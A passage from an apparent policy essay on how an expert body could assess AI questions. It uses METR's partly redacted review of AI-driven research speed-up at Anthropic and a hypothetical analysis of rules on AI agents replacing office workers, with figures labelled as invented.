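Such a case arose on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found other weaknesses, this time in cryptography that the internet already uses. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had good reason to be careful, since publishing a weakness can help attackers, but CIRG's kind of open review is impossible until the details are public.

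### Access to company evidence

Between August and October 2026, METR, the evaluator that investigated the OpenAI incident, tried another way of assessing private evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

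METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier pace. One measure, based on benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times, or 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

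Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

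Readers still got something valuable. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but adds that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, conclusions that no outsider could have reached from the public report alone.

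The arrangement's obvious weakness is that the company under assessment decided what the public could see. Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other AI developers. That is both a safety concern and a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each influenced a given redaction. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material. White accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a tradeoff.

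An assessment body could reduce the problem without publishing secrets. A second group of evaluators could read the same files and say whether they reached the same conclusion. An arbiter trusted by both sides could rule on disputed redactions. Jackson and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the general findings and approved technical bodies get the detail. They also suggest legal protection for companies that report dangers in good faith before they have a fix. Their model for a neutral body to collect such reports is NASA's aviation safety reporting system, which was set up because airlines hesitated to give data directly to regulators.

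No law currently obliges companies to cooperate with an AI assessment body, so they can still refuse. The body therefore needs a rule for findings based on evidence its authors have not seen. For example, they could label such a finding as resting on "one outside review, most evidence withheld" and never give it their highest level of confidence.

### Should governments slow the use of AI agents in office work?

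Suppose a government puts this question to a 30-member body that follows the rules suggested above. The members can't answer it as asked, because "should" depends on values and "slow" could mean many things. They ask for options, and the government offers two. It could make firms give a year's notice before replacing office staff with AI agents, or it could allow replacement and pay to retrain those who lose their jobs. Trade unions, employers and opposition parties may each add another option, so that the government doesn't choose them all.

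The members then list the factual parts:

- Which office tasks can agents do reliably, and what do they cost once someone has checked their work?
- Are firms dismissing people, or just not hiring new ones?
- How long do people who lose office jobs take to find work, and at what pay?
- Would a notice rule save jobs, or would firms hire fewer people or move the work abroad?
- How much output would the rule cost, and who would have received the gains?

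The body can answer some of these questions with payroll records. Developers know how customers use their agents, so access to that information is important. Assessing the effects of an untried rule is partly forecasting, so the members give separate estimates and publish the spread.

They might produce two conditional findings, with figures invented here:

1. If the government requires a year's notice, 40,000 to 90,000 fewer office workers will lose their jobs over three years, and total output will be $6 billion to $15 billion lower (medium confidence).
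2. If the government pays for retraining instead, job losses will stay about the same, but 30 to 50 per cent of those affected will regain their old pay within two years, compared with 20 to 35 per cent without it (low confidence).

On these figures, the notice rule could cost from about $67,000 to $375,000 for each job loss it avoids. Ministers with different values might therefore agree or disagree about the rule, depending on the true cost. The members should tell them this and say which new data would narrow the range fastest.

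Several choices would remain whatever the data showed.

| Choice left over | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How much output to give up for each job kept | The legislature, after the government makes a proposal |
| Whether to protect people in work at the expense of young people looking for their first job | The legislature, with advice from a citizens' assembly |
| How sure to be before restricting firms | The government, which announces its threshold before it sees the findings |
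| Whether work has a worth beyond its pay | Voters and their representatives |

Dissent would appear in different places depending on its subject. Suppose six members think the notice rule would save fewer than 10,000 jobs, because firms would stop replacing people who leave. The body would print their estimate beside the main one, along with their reason and a proposed test, which is to track hiring in affected firms during the rule's first year. A seventh member accepts every number but thinks a society should put protecting jobs ahead of almost everything else. That view doesn't dispute a finding, and the member can argue for it in public like anyone else. The assembly would publish its votes, and the record of the legislature's debates would show why the losing side objected.

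All this could take eight months or more, and the agents would improve in the meantime. The members should therefore state the assumptions that matter most, such as how often someone has to correct an agent's work, and reopen the findings if one of them turns out to be wrong. The procedure can't stop a government from ignoring the answer, but it can make it harder for a minister to claim that the experts chose the policy.

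### Signs of failure

Outsiders could watch for several warning signs:

- The summary is weaker than the chapters behind it, as happened with the IPCC's income groups in 2014.
- Members report no dissent for years, although a private survey of them would show a wide spread.
- Events keep falling outside the body's ranges on the same side, as AI's results in mathematics did with many forecasts.
- Members argue more about dates and procedures than about evidence.
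- Most of its advice consists of sentences that any government could accept, such as a call to "strike a careful balance".
- A growing share of its main findings depends on evidence that only the companies have seen.
- Ministers quote it as the reason for a choice between values that its members never made.

Some of these signs can also occur in a healthy body. A run of misses may be bad luck if the forecasts all depended on the same event, and members may report little dissent because the evidence is strong. An outside review can help distinguish these cases from real problems. Bommasani notes that the IPCC had such a review in 2010, when its chair and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council to examine its whole process. Reviewers of an AI body would need to compare early drafts, comments and final text, so the body would have to keep all three from its first report onwards.
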